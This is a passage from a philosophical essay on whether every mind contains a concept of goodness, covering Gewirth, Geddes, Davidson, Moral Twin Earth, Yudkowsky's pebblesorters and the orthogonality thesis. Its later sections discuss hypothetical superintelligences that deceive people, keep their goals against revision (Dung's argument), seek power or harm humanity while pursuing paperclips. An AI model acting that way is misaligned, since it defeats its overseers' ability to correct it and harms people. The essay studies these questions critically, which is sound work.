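The first of these lines contains most of what MacIntyre would dispute. It moves from what is good for one agent to an "ought" whose formal symbol doesn't specify who has the obligation. If it did, the premise might mean only that I ought to protect my freedom, and the proof would need a further premise to explain why you ought to leave it alone. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say this was the weakest premise they could find that made the proof work. They limit it to what an agent must regard as good by definition, so it doesn't turn every passing wish into an obligation.

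The line about interference is also odd because it implies that whenever someone's freedom and well-being are impossible, somebody is interfering with them. An avalanche can make both impossible without anyone interfering. Another added premise is that anything that is an agent from one standpoint is an agent from every standpoint. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller point out that this gives agents a kind of ability to recognise one another, which real people have often lacked towards foreigners or slaves.

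They also used a program called Nitpick to check that the premises don't contradict each other. It found a tiny model, with two possible worlds and one individual, in which all the premises are true, so they are consistent. The conclusion follows from these premises, but philosophers still have to decide whether they are actually true. The proof identifies exactly which premises they need to examine.

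If the premises are true, Gewirth's argument gives more definite results than the others. Ruth's tenants are agents and need warmth to live their lives, so she must accept that they have a right to it. But the principle leaves much of morality open, including what people owe to animals that aren't agents and what to do when one person's freedom conflicts with another's well-being. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller mention a proposal to use the principle to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. That would require a machine that has these commitments and also works out what they are and acts on them.

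### Geddes on heuristics, particles and beauty

In his 2005 post, Geddes looks for morality in thinking rather than in action. No mind has the time and memory to try every possible line of argument, so it needs heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which to follow. Geddes says that heuristics are value judgments, and cites scientists who talk about "an elegant proof". Harder problems have many more possible lines of argument, and so need more heuristics. Geddes imagines turning a knob to raise a mind's IQ, and argues that past a certain point, value judgments dominate its problem solving and intelligence becomes almost the same thing as morality.

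Geddes is right that thinking needs some way to rank options. A chess program does this when it counts a rook as worth about five pawns, but this ranking only concerns what helps to win at chess. A stronger program may make many more and subtler judgments of this kind and still have none about whether to let a child win. A bank robber also needs good heuristics, and needs better ones to break into a more secure vault. Geddes uses "value" first for what is useful in solving a problem and then for what is morally good, but raising a mind's intelligence increases only the first.

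He also argues in the same post that a mind needs orderly rules to connect its predictions with its choices, and that these rules would be an objective morality. One such rule is to choose the action that will probably lead to the best result by the mind's own standards. This rule works equally well for a mind that wants to cure malaria and one that wants to spread it, much as one would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

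Geddes also appeals to the free will theorem, which the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen proved in 2004. In the popular form he quotes, if experimenters have some free will, then so do elementary particles. More precisely, if nothing in the past fixes which directions physicists choose for measuring a particle's spin, then, given some assumptions from physics, nothing in the past fixes the particle's response either. Geddes concludes that particles have volition and are therefore moral agents, and that brains made of particles must have moral laws built into them.

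The theorem assumes that experimenters are free but doesn't show it. More importantly, "free" here means only that the past doesn't settle what happens. A particle can be free in this sense without wanting anything or being able to tell right from wrong. And if free particles made brains moral, they would make bricks moral too, since bricks are made of the same kinds of particles.

By 2008 Geddes had turned to beauty. *10 Big Cog-Sci/AGI ideas* (Geddes, 2008) starts from the point that infinitely many theories fit any finite set of observations. For example, the next number after 2, 4 and 8 could be 16, if the rule is doubling, or 14, if the rule is to square the position, subtract the position and add 2. Most people expect 16 because doubling is simpler. Geddes thinks this preference for simple theories, known as Occam's razor, depends on a sense of elegance. In *The Super-Intelligence (SI)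 speaks*, his imaginary machine adds that nobody could reason without an inborn notion of beauty, that all universal values are forms of beauty, and that any truly general intelligence must therefore be friendly. Geddes called the ten ideas "entertaining speculation only", so it would be unfair to treat them as a finished theory.

The opening point is sound, and philosophers of science have long worried about it. Observations alone don't determine which theory to accept, so any mind that learns must start with some preferences among theories. But a program can prefer the theory with the shortest description without finding it beautiful. Even a mind that does enjoy elegant theories may not care about making the world more beautiful, just as a detective can prefer the simplest explanation of a murder without caring whether murders are simple. And if a mind did want to fill the world with beauty,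 people might be in the way. So Geddes's arguments from thought could establish at most that every thinking mind has standards for thinking well.

### Cuneo's parity argument

Terence Cuneo defends a link between standards of thinking and moral standards without conflating the two. His 2007 parity argument is that if there are no moral facts, there are no facts about what people ought to believe either. But he says there clearly are facts about what people ought to believe. For example, someone who has seen an X-ray of his broken leg ought to believe it is broken, even if he would rather not. Cuneo concludes that there are moral facts too.

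Some realists try to make moral facts seem less strange by comparing them to facts about what we ought to believe, and Cuneo adds that the two kinds overlap. A scientist who hides an awkward result, or a judge who ignores half the evidence, seems to fail both morally and intellectually. Anyone who rejects moral facts because they are strange should therefore also reject facts about what we ought to believe, and then has to say that nobody ought to believe anything, including the case against morality.

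A critic can accept that last result, because a claim can be true even if nobody ought to believe it. Or he can deny that evidence involves any "ought". A falling barometer indicates that rain is more likely, which is a fact about the weather and not a demand on anyone. Someone who ignores the barometer will get wet more often, but on this view he hasn't broken a rule that binds him whatever he wants. Cuneo would answer that people who call a belief unreasonable seem to be criticising the believer as well as predicting his mistakes, and that this view leaves out the criticism.

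If Cuneo is right, there are moral facts, but they needn't be present in anyone's mind. His argument supports the presence claim most when applied to a particular thinker. When Ruth reads her gas bill, she accepts that she ought to believe the figure on it, however much she dislikes it. So she can't consistently dismiss her duty to her tenants by saying that no "ought" could bind her against her wishes. But she could still believe that a landlord owes her tenants only what is in the lease, and nothing about how she reads gas bills would show her that she was wrong.

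## Must we share a concept of goodness with any mind we can understand?

Korsgaard and Gewirth looked for morality in what a single agent has to accept, while the American philosopher Donald Davidson started with one mind trying to understand another. He argued in *Problems of Rationality* (2004) that we can't make sense of a creature's words and actions unless we find that it shares many of our beliefs and values. If he was right, we couldn't recognise a mind with wholly alien values as a mind.

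### Interpreting a stranger

In one of Davidson's examples, a climber wants to see into the next valley. An easy mountain may have the view, and a hard one certainly has it. Suppose the easy climb with the view is worth 10 to her, the hard climb 5, and the easy climb without the view 0. If she thinks the easy mountain has a 70 per cent chance of the view, the easy climb is worth 0.7 times 10, or 7, and she takes it. At 30 per cent it is worth only 3, so she takes the hard one.

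A man who sees her set off up the easy mountain and knows her values can tell that she thinks the view more likely than not. But if she hardly minds a steep path and the hard climb is worth 9 to her, the same choice means that she is over 90 per cent sure of the view. If steep paths exhaust her and the hard climb is worth 1, she may think the view quite unlikely. He can't tell from her choice alone which of these is true.

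If she speaks a language he has never heard, he can't simply ask her. To find out what her words mean, he has to guess what she believes when she says them. So he can't work out any one of her beliefs, desires and meanings without assuming something about the other two.

Davidson suggested that an observer start with which sentences a speaker would rather have true, which he might discover before he knows what any of them mean. Davidson used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory to sketch how the pattern of these preferences could reveal her expression for "not both", from which one can define "not", "and" and "or". The pattern could then reveal how confident she is of each sentence. Next, the observer looks at what changes her confidence. If she becomes certain of a sentence in a downpour and is less sure of it when she can't see well, it is probably about rain. Davidson wanted to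 show that the pattern contains enough information to work out what she means, provided that the observer interprets her charitably. He didn't think that anyone learns a language this way.

Under the principle of charity, an interpreter assumes that a speaker is mostly consistent, is mostly right about plain matters, and mostly wants things he can see the point of. Otherwise he could decide that her word for rain means sunshine, that she is always wrong about the weather, and that she carries an umbrella because she hopes it will get her wet. Charity is like the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought people need to infer goals from behaviour. But Davidson thought charity was compulsory, "the only policy available if we want to understand other people".

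### From beliefs to values

A person can be wrong about something only if she is right about many other things. She might wrongly believe, for example, that there is a snake in the barn. But if she also says that snakes have four legs, eat grass and give milk, she probably uses the word "snake" to mean cow.

Davidson thought desires work in a similar way. When the climber walks towards a stream on a hot day, the observer supposes she wants a drink, because that is what he would want. In "The Interpersonal Comparison of Values", Davidson describes a pressure towards agreement in preference, though he allows that preferences can differ more from the interpreter's own than beliefs can. He didn't mean that people happen to be alike. Nor did he mean that we should be generous about their motives, since we can decide whether to be generous only after we have worked out what their motives are.

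Davidson went further in "The Objectivity of Values", where he expected people to agree on their basic values if they had all the non-evaluative facts right and fully understood one another. If neither ignorance nor confusion explained a remaining difference, he thought someone had misinterpreted someone else. In "Expressing Evaluations", he wrote that a creature we couldn't understand, even in principle, through our own beliefs and values would not have what we mean by "thoughts".

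One could object that the observer is only reading his own values into the climber. Davidson replied that an interpretation like this could count as a distortion only if we had some other idea of what beliefs and desires are "really" like, and we don't. His reply won't satisfy people who expect brain science to provide such an idea. According to Lillehammer's *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, the philosopher David Lewis considered a similar link between mind and value and judged it "too good to be true".

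### How much agreement does it take?

Lillehammer grants Davidson's theory of the mind and asks what follows from it about values. The safest conclusions are rather formal. It is hard to credit a creature with beliefs or wants at all if its beliefs constantly contradict each other, or if it never does what it thinks will get it what it wants. The theory gives less support to conclusions about justice. Davidson himself wrote that fairness, justice and social welfare play "no favored role" when we work out what people prefer, and Lillehammer points out that communists, libertarians and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice.

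Lillehammer also doesn't think that agreeing on the facts would always end such disputes. Whether to compliment someone may depend on whether it will do him good, which is itself a question of value. People also have to apply old words to new cases, and competent speakers argue about the tests for using a word like "just". Even if we say that they have slightly different concepts of justice and so don't really disagree, they would still have to decide which concept to use in setting the income tax.

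"Sharing" a value is also ambiguous. In Lillehammer's example, Harry and Andy may each want pickled eels for himself, or they may both want Harry to have the eels. The two castaways with one bottle of water share a desire in the first sense. They understand each other perfectly, and they may kill each other. So an interpreter could find a creature's hunger, fear and curiosity entirely familiar without finding that it cares about anyone else. A defender of Davidson might add that conversation takes some cooperation, since speakers have to want their hearers to understand them. But a con man also wants his victim to understand him, so this kind of cooperation doesn't require caring about the hearer.

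Any two minds could share many values without there being a value that all minds share. Imagine ten people and ten values, with each person lacking a different one. Any two of them have eight values in common, which should be enough for them to understand each other, yet no value belongs to all ten. Lillehammer points out that no particular substantial value has to be shared if there is enough agreement elsewhere. Even Anscombe's man who wants a saucer of mud might be intelligible if the rest of his mind were in order. The dissertation *Language and the Objectivity of Value* defends the stronger thesis that all thinking creatures share certain basic values. To derive this from the principle of charity, one would have to show that some values are as hard to do without as consistency is. Even then, a complete morality would require far more than a few such values.

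### Minds that nobody interprets

Davidson's test for a mind is whether someone could understand the creature in principle, so a hermit still has a mind when he is alone. But Davidson also held that a creature can have thoughts only if it communicates with others. He argued that to believe something, a creature must grasp that it could be mistaken, and that it can get this idea only through communication. A hermit who learned to speak as a child would presumably meet this requirement, but a mouse would not, however well it finds its way around.

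This makes Davidson's conclusion much narrower than the presence claim, which covers every mind that has experiences. A mouse can be in pain whether or not it has thoughts in Davidson's sense, and his argument gives no reason to expect it to share any of our values. He also did not think that typed conversation could show that a computer has thoughts. An interpreter would also have to see which things in their shared world cause the computer's answers, and the computer would need a history of dealing with that world.

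Failing to understand a creature is also poor evidence that it has no thoughts. Davidson recalls that Darwin took the natives of Patagonia for simple brutes whose language was a series of grunts. Thomas Bridges, a missionary there in the 1880s, found that the language's vocabulary and grammar were more complex than anyone had suspected. Someone who can't make sense of an alien's behaviour may have met a creature without thoughts, or may need to spend twenty years learning its language. If he refuses to call anything a mind until its values look familiar, his definition of "mind" is the only reason he will never meet one with alien values.

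### The missionary and the cannibals

Perhaps minds could share a concept of goodness while disagreeing almost completely about what is good. In 1952 the British philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals. By coincidence, their most general word of praise is also "good". They understand that he is praising the people he calls good, but they are astonished that he praises the meek and gentle. They use the word for bold men who collect more scalps than average.

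Hare concluded that the missionary and the cannibals mean the same thing by "good". Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, report that many other philosophers have concluded this too. As Merli (2002) explains in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, Hare reasoned that if the missionary and the cannibals meant different things, they would only be talking past each other, but they really do disagree about scalps. Hare thought the meaning they share is the word's role, which is to commend.

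If a concept of goodness consists only of that, it could easily be very widespread, but it wouldn't settle whether being gentle or collecting scalps is good. Locke made a similar complaint about the principle that virtue is the best worship, because it gives people no guidance on what to do.

Davidson's followers could reply that Hare's cannibals aren't very alien. Courage and strength are useful to people with dangerous neighbours, and the missionary can see why they admire them. He must already have worked out much of what the cannibals want to learn that their word is a word of praise. Yudkowsky's pebblesorters, imaginary creatures who care only about the sizes of heaps of pebbles, would be a harder test. Davidson allowed that when speakers depart wildly from our use of a word, we may decide that they don't mean what we do by it. On his view, then, a word with the same role as our "good"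 can be applied to some things we wouldn't call good, such as collecting scalps, but its application can't be completely different from ours.

### Moral Twin Earth

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound other than H2O. People there call this liquid "water". Putnam thought that their word refers to their liquid and ours to H2O, so an Earth chemist who says "water is H2O" isn't contradicting a chemist there who says "water is not H2O".

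Richard Boyd, the realist who thinks moral facts are natural facts, applied a similar theory to moral words. On his account, "good" refers to the natural property that regulates how people use the word, even if they are mistaken about that property. This lets people with very different moral opinions talk about the same thing. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons answered in the early 1990s with Moral Twin Earth, an imagined planet where people use "right" and "good" to guide their conduct as we do, but a different property regulates their use of the words.

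Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, use Martians to make a similar point. Suppose that humans who reflected as well as possible would all judge acts by their results, while Martians who did so would all judge them by whether they respect certain duties. If each group's moral words refer to what its own best theory describes, a human who says it is right to kill one person to save five doesn't contradict a Martian who says it is wrong. Horgan and Timmons find this absurd. If humans and Martians met and learned each other's languages, they would surely translate each other's moral words and start arguing. Horgan and Timmons add that people on Earth may already differ in this way. Putnam thought it was permissible for governments to pay for schools and welfare, and his colleague Robert Nozick thought it wasn't. Both had considered the question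 for years, and it would be strange to say that they had merely misunderstood each other's words.

Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk the intuitions behind such cases, and Horgan and Timmons defended them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Elliott and Isserow argue in *Moral Kombat* that disagreement between communities raises no special difficulty for analytic naturalism, the view that moral words can be defined in natural terms.

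In *'Good' On Twin Earth*, Sayre-McCord (1997) offers realists a way to say that humans and Martians really do disagree. He thinks moral words refer to moral kinds, and the best moral theory sorts things into these kinds as chemistry sorts liquids. A cowrie shell and a banknote have little in common chemically, but both have been money. Likewise, the acts that humans and Martians call right might differ in every way that interests a scientist and still belong to one moral kind. The difficulty is that humans and Martians would also disagree about which moral theory is best.

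Sinhababu (2018), in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, gives a version of the problem that concerns one person's moral judgment. You wake in hospital after a spaceship crash, unsure which of two planets you come from, and it seems to you that pushing a man off a bridge to save others is wrong. Then a forensics team finds that you come from the planet where total happiness regulates the use of moral words, and the nurse blames your opinion on brain damage. Most people would probably not feel that the forensics report settled whether to push the man.

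### Rival oughts

Horgan and Timmons infer from the shared role of moral words that two communities disagree. Eklund (2012), in *Alternative Normative Concepts*, asks whether both communities might instead be right. He imagines people whose "good", "right" and "ought" have the same role in guiding action as ours but apply to different things. Even if these people never make a mistake by their own standard and always do what they "ought" to do, they still do wrong by ours.

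As with Clarke-Doane's "ought-twin", neither community can break the tie by appealing to its own word. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026), Eklund treats such rivals as a problem for what he calls ardent realism, roughly the view that reality itself favours some ways of acting over others. A review of his 2017 book, *Choosing Normative Concepts*, calls this an argument from symmetry.

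Realists can answer that such a community is impossible. Perhaps any word used to settle what to do refers to the same property, whoever uses it. In that case, if two communities apply the word to different things, at least one is mistaken about what it ought to do. Eklund thinks this may not be enough, because concepts with slightly different roles could still compete. The principle of charity wouldn't rule out these rival concepts either. Two communities could agree about food, safety, promises and nearly everything else, and still have different answers about the man on the bridge.

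If the realists are right, every creature that uses a word to settle what to do is talking about true morality, including Hare's cannibals. But people talked about water, which is H2O, for thousands of years before anyone knew any chemistry, and many were sure it was an element. In the same way, the cannibals could have talked about goodness all their lives and been wrong about nearly everything it requires. Of the five ways in which goodness might be in Ruth's mind, this comes closest to something she could still learn.

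## Could there be a mind with no goodness in it?

The presence claim covers every sentient mind, so a single exception would refute it. If the arguments of Korsgaard, Gewirth or Davidson worked, they would rule out some exceptions in advance. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that possible minds vary so much that hardly anything is true of them all.

### Counting possible minds

Yudkowsky considered only minds that could be fully described in a trillion bits or less. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so there are two to the power of a trillion descriptions of exactly that length. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he concludes that any claim of the form "all minds do X" has that many chances to be false, while "some mind does X" has that many chances to be true. Everyone who has ever lived takes up a tiny part of this space, according to Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*. So most questions about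 what an artificial intelligence would do have no answer until someone specifies which artificial intelligence they mean.

The count doesn't prove much by itself. Most strings of a trillion bits describe nothing that works, let alone a mind. More importantly, if every mind logically had to have a concept of goodness, no number of descriptions would include an exception. In the same way, none of the infinitely many even numbers greater than 2 is prime, because all are divisible by 2. Yudkowsky allows for this, since he expects to find only minds whose properties are logically consistent. He dismisses people who say that anything lacking their favourite property is "by definition" not a mind. He is right that a definition chosen to win an argument settles nothing, but Korsgaard and Davidson gave reasons for their views, and the count doesn't show that those reasons are wrong.

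### The little grey man

Yudkowsky's better argument doesn't depend on counting. Suppose a mind contains a transistor that outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts a certain argument. Someone could build a nearly identical mind with a little grey man under a trapdoor beneath the transistor, who climbs out and sets the voltage to −3, so that this mind rejects the argument. This breaks no laws of physics, because the builder put him there. Anyone who thinks the argument must convince every mind has to suppose that something nobody built in would stop him.

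Yudkowsky thinks universal arguments seem plausible because people picture a program as instructions to a servant, who can refuse foolish ones. They imagine a "ghost" in the machine, with a core of reasonableness that can overrule the code. But the machine has nothing besides its code to do the overruling. Even if designers wrote a program that reviews its own goals, the reviewing part would be more code, with whatever standards they had given it. Deleting every assumption from a mind would leave something like a rock, not a perfectly unprejudiced philosopher.

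A reader sympathetic to moral realism replied that designers could teach a machine what people think about right and wrong, and let it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code would run while the machine made that judgment, and where the code would come from. The reader answered that if people already knew, the machine wouldn't be cleverer than they are. The reader is partly right, because programmers can write a chess program that finds moves they would never have thought of, but they still have to tell it what counts as winning.

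Universal Morality in Geddes's theory is something like the ghost, but the grey man is a poor counterexample to the theory. The minds with and without him are the same apart from the trapdoor. If one contains a complete concept of goodness, the other does too, but the grey man stops it from having any effect there. Geddes could call him Personal Morality. Yudkowsky shows that no argument would persuade every possible mind, but this doesn't settle whether every mind contains a complete concept of goodness.

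A mind that lacks the concept would refute the presence claim, and very simple minds are better candidates than very clever ones. Imagine a creature that can only feel warm or cold and move towards warmth. Suppose a thousand bits describe its mind completely, and any complete description of morality takes at least a million. If its mind contained all of morality, a description of that mind plus a short instruction for reading morality off it would describe morality in far fewer than a million bits. So its mind can't contain all of morality.

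Geddes says that simple minds hold a blurred copy of the concept of goodness, but a copy blurred enough to fit into a thousand bits would lose nearly all of the concept's content. He could reply that morality is simple and follows from one short principle, or that nothing as simple as a thousand-bit system can feel. Neither reply is absurd, and nobody knows how complex a mind must be to have experiences.

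### Minds that reject logic

No argument in mathematics or science would persuade every possible mind, yet some people think that moral realism must be false if no moral argument would. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, an essay from 2013, points out that some possible minds reject modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise plays someone who accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles adds a premise saying that the conclusion follows. The tortoise accepts that premise too, but still not the conclusion, and they could repeat this step forever.

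Some possible minds learn backwards, so that the more often they see something, the less they expect to see it again. Suppose a mind has drawn four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. If it follows Laplace's rule of succession, it adds one imaginary ball of each colour and gives the next ball a 5 in 7 chance of being red. Yudkowsky notes that a mind with different starting assumptions can obey the same laws of probability and arrive at 2 in 7. Such a mind can defend its way of reasoning even if it has always failed, because it takes past failure as evidence of future success. The existence of such minds doesn't mean there is no fact about what is in the barrel, and there could likewise be moral facts that some minds would never accept.

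The comparison gives realists only limited support, however. A reader of the 2013 essay objected that every sufficiently sane and intelligent mind would eventually accept modern physics. But a sane and intelligent machine that wanted only paperclips, a stock example in this debate, might never come to value life or beauty. A mind that reasons backwards about barrels will also be wrong about food and cliffs, and probably won't survive long, while a mind with no interest in goodness could get everything else right.

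### The pebblesorters

In a fable, Yudkowsky describes a species whose one passion is sorting pebbles into correct heaps. The pebblesorters think that the only good reason to eat, mate or trade is to sort more pebbles. They agree that heaps of 23 and 29 are correct, but they can't say why. A leader called Biko once declared 91 correct, and his followers built many such heaps. Over the centuries, educated pebblesorters came to feel that 91 was wrong, and they scattered them. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19. Human readers may notice that the correct numbers are the primes. (91 is 7 times 13, and 1,957 is 19 times 103.)

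The pebblesorters plan to build an artificial intelligence. A few relativists warn that it might make heaps of 8. Most pebblesorters find this ridiculous, because an AI with a brain the size of a planet would surely see that 8 is incorrect. Their own history seems to support them, since they have come to agree about larger heaps as they have become better educated. Their nearest animal relatives make heaps of only 2 or 3, and occasionally an incorrect 9.

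They are half right. A superintelligence could easily work out which heaps they call correct, as a human reader can, but the reader can do this without feeling any urge to build one.

A fable can't prove that such creatures are possible, and Geddes could say that real pebblesorters would have goodness hidden by their passion for pebbles. But the story weakens a common reason for thinking that every mind contains goodness. Pebblesorters argue, feel regret and make what looks to them like moral progress. People often take such things as signs of a conscience that everyone shares, but the pebblesorters' arguments, regret and progress are all about prime numbers. Their concept of correctness is even complete, in the sense that their rule settles every case, including the heaps they still fight about. So even if every mind contained a complete standard, different minds might contain different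 ones.

### Yudkowsky's change of view

Yudkowsky once reasoned much as the pebblesorters do. He included himself, as "Eliezer1996", in a list of people who hoped that a free artificial mind would find its own way to virtue. The younger Yudkowsky had used his intelligence to put together his own code of ethics, and he thought nobody could explain a moral puzzle such as the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee, so he inferred that a superintelligence would be supremely moral.

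Yudkowsky argued in a 1990s email debate with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that nobody yet knew the objective morality, and that people should leave moral questions to the superintelligences they created. Bostrom objected that people already know some moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. Yudkowsky didn't claim to know even that, though he thought it at least 90 per cent likely that such torture wasn't right and said he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. Bostrom also thought people might have a duty to make sure that those now alive survived the arrival of superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered that if this was the moral thing to do, the same reasoning would bind the machines. He admitted that there would be a real problem if morality didn't bind them, but saw no way to find out except by trying.

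He also reasoned, as a kind of wager, that if there is real moral value, a superintelligence will probably discover it, and if there is none, a world in which the machine kills everyone is no worse than any other. But the machine might discover moral value and ignore it. And people's lives may matter a great deal to people, even if nothing else in the universe requires anyone to care.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that his embarrassing error had been to take "a mysterious view of morality". According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, his "folly broke" when he fully understood the idea of an optimisation process, which is anything that steers the world towards particular outcomes. Such a process can be very effective whatever the outcomes are. Geddes, who was not convinced, replied to the 2008 posts with *The Super-Intelligence (SI) speaks*, in which a machine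 corrects a Yudkowsky newly revived from frozen storage in about 2100.

### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gave the orthogonality thesis its name and standard form. The thesis is that intelligence and goals can vary independently. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be highly intelligent in this sense and want only to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thinks such a machine would be easier to create than one with human values. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

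David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. If he was right, learning moral truths wouldn't change what a machine wants. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Even then, a strong enough desire for paperclips might outweigh any motive that comes with a moral belief, or a highly intelligent machine might not acquire the relevant beliefs. A powerful machine might also work so differently from people that it has nothing much like beliefs or desires. So Bostrom's version of the thesis doesn't require internalism (the view that moral beliefs motivate by themselves) to be false, although Yudkowsky listed its falsity as part of the thesis.

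Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* also describes a stronger version of the thesis, in which a mind with a strange goal faces no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. If an alien credibly offered people a million dollars for every paperclip, they would have no special trouble thinking of ways to make many. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning.

Stuart Armstrong wrote the fullest defence of the orthogonality thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complicated to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He argues that a highly intelligent agent could have nearly any other goal.

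Armstrong's first example is AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong asks readers to imagine an agent like it trying to design a practical machine that shares its goal. If the agent could succeed, such a machine is possible, whoever designs it. Anyone who disagrees has to say that for some goals, even a highly motivated society with huge resources and a million years would fail to build an efficient machine that pursued them.

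Armstrong also imagines an "oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. If someone connected it to an ordinary machine programmed to maximize paperclips, the machine could query the oracle about the outcome of each possible plan and carry out the one that yields the most paperclips. Together they would amount to a superintelligent paperclip maker. To rule this out, critics would have to say that nobody could build an oracle, or that it would stop giving accurate answers once someone connected it to a machine with the wrong goal.

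Armstrong disputes the view that all superintelligences would end up with the same few goals. He argues that designers who wanted something else would see this coming and do everything they could to prevent it. He repeats an online commenter's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He says he has made the thesis more likely for machines people could actually build, but hasn't proved it.

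Armstrong's arguments give designers good reason not to rely on intelligence to make a machine good, but they are weaker against the presence claim. He deliberately uses "intelligence" to mean efficiency, and an efficient program needn't feel anything. If it feels nothing, the presence claim doesn't cover it. His thesis is also about what machines pursue, not what they know. The oracle might know a great deal about goodness, if only because people would ask it how others would react to their plans.

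### Would a superintelligence see that paperclips are pointless?

Several philosophers think that a mind can't excel at everything else but be hopeless at morality. Müller and Cannon argue that since people can ask whether their goals are sensible, a machine better than people at every kind of thinking could too. Peter Railton suggests that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to ethical considerations may have a common root, which would make it hard to remove one without damaging the other. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar point about the paperclip machine, which would have to master human moral philosophy to deceive people, yet never use it to question its own directive. Aaronson accepts that such a machine is possible, but denies that this is trivial.

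Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that a machine may be able to revise its goals but have no motive to do so. Someone who wants her football team to win, Dung points out, has a reason to keep that desire, because without it she might join the other side. Likewise, a machine that wants only paperclips would expect fewer of them if it started to want something else. It might write excellent ethics papers without caring about their conclusions.

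People revise their deepest goals, or at least seem to. Dung suggests that a machine's final goal may be more like the human drives for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons away. The comparison doesn't fully support his view, since hunger strikers refuse food on principle while still feeling hungry. But they already care about the principle, while the paperclip machine, by assumption, cares only about paperclips.

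Olle Häggström has pointed out that some popular views in moral philosophy seem to imply that a superintelligence would be moral. If there are objective moral truths, and people or machines can know them, a superintelligence would know them. If internalism is also true, it would be moved to act on them. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism. (Anywhere from about 7 to 41 per cent could have accepted both, and Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists.)

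Dung answers that internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgment. Internalists usually accept that a professor of ethics could say all the right things and feel no pull towards doing them, but they deny that such a professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. Similarly, if a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalists can conclude that it never really judged killing to be wrong, though Dung remarks that this isn't comforting.

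A sentient machine that nothing could move to act well would also be a problem for Geddes. If externalism is true, a mind can judge that an act is good without being moved to do it, so the presence claim could hold without making anyone safer. If a strong form of internalism is true, real moral judgments always motivate, so the machine makes none. Some internalists would add that it lacks moral concepts altogether, which would make it a counterexample to the presence claim.

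### Petersen's unfinished paperclips

Other critics think intelligence and goals aren't as separate as Bostrom's argument needs them to be. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, even though he has no false beliefs about Tuesdays. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, and some realists think a sufficiently rational machine would likewise see that paperclips are a silly goal. Bostrom replies that the man may be irrational but could still be superb at planning, which is all the orthogonality thesis requires.

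Sharon Street imagined such a person in more detail and called her Hortense. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. But she knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) thinks that someone who has to force her future self to follow her plans like this isn't good at planning after all.

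Petersen argues from Bostrom's own assumptions that a superintelligence might well turn out moral. The goal "make as many paperclips as possible" is unfinished, because it leaves open whether staples count, for example, or clips too small to hold any paper. Programmers can't settle all such questions in advance, so the machine has to work out what its goal is. Petersen thinks it can do this only by making its goals and beliefs fit together as well as possible.

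A machine that plans coherently has to cooperate with its future selves. But software can copy and alter itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future selves and its descendants. Petersen thinks the machine will also see its designers as predecessors whose goals it carries on. If they built it to make paperclips, they presumably wanted paperclips that people could use, which requires people. Since there is no sharp line between the designers' goals and everyone else's, the machine will end up trying to reconcile the goals of all creatures. Petersen thinks ethical reasoning may simply be the attempt to reconcile them.

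He gives this only about a 30 per cent chance of being right. A machine might have a goal simple enough to program in full, such as making clips of one exact alloy and shape, and he admits that such a machine would still be very dangerous. He also accepts Allan Gibbard's point that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could want to maximise suffering, so coherence isn't obviously enough for morality.

The backward step seems the weakest. A son whose parents raised him to take over the farm can understand what they hoped for and still become a dentist. A machine unsure of its goal might study its designers' wishes, but it would need some reason to treat them as its own. And if Petersen is right, the machine becomes moral by learning what others want, so his argument doesn't show that goodness was in it from the start.

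### Evolved minds and built ones

Recent writers still disagree about the thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses it as a premise, arguing that training a system to be very good at finding means to ends doesn't guarantee that it will aim at human welfare or at what is objectively good. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defends it by separating intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal well, from wisdom, which includes asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. Müller and Cannon could reply that a machine with superhuman general ability would be good at asking that too, but this wouldn't answer Dung's question of why the machine would act on the answer.

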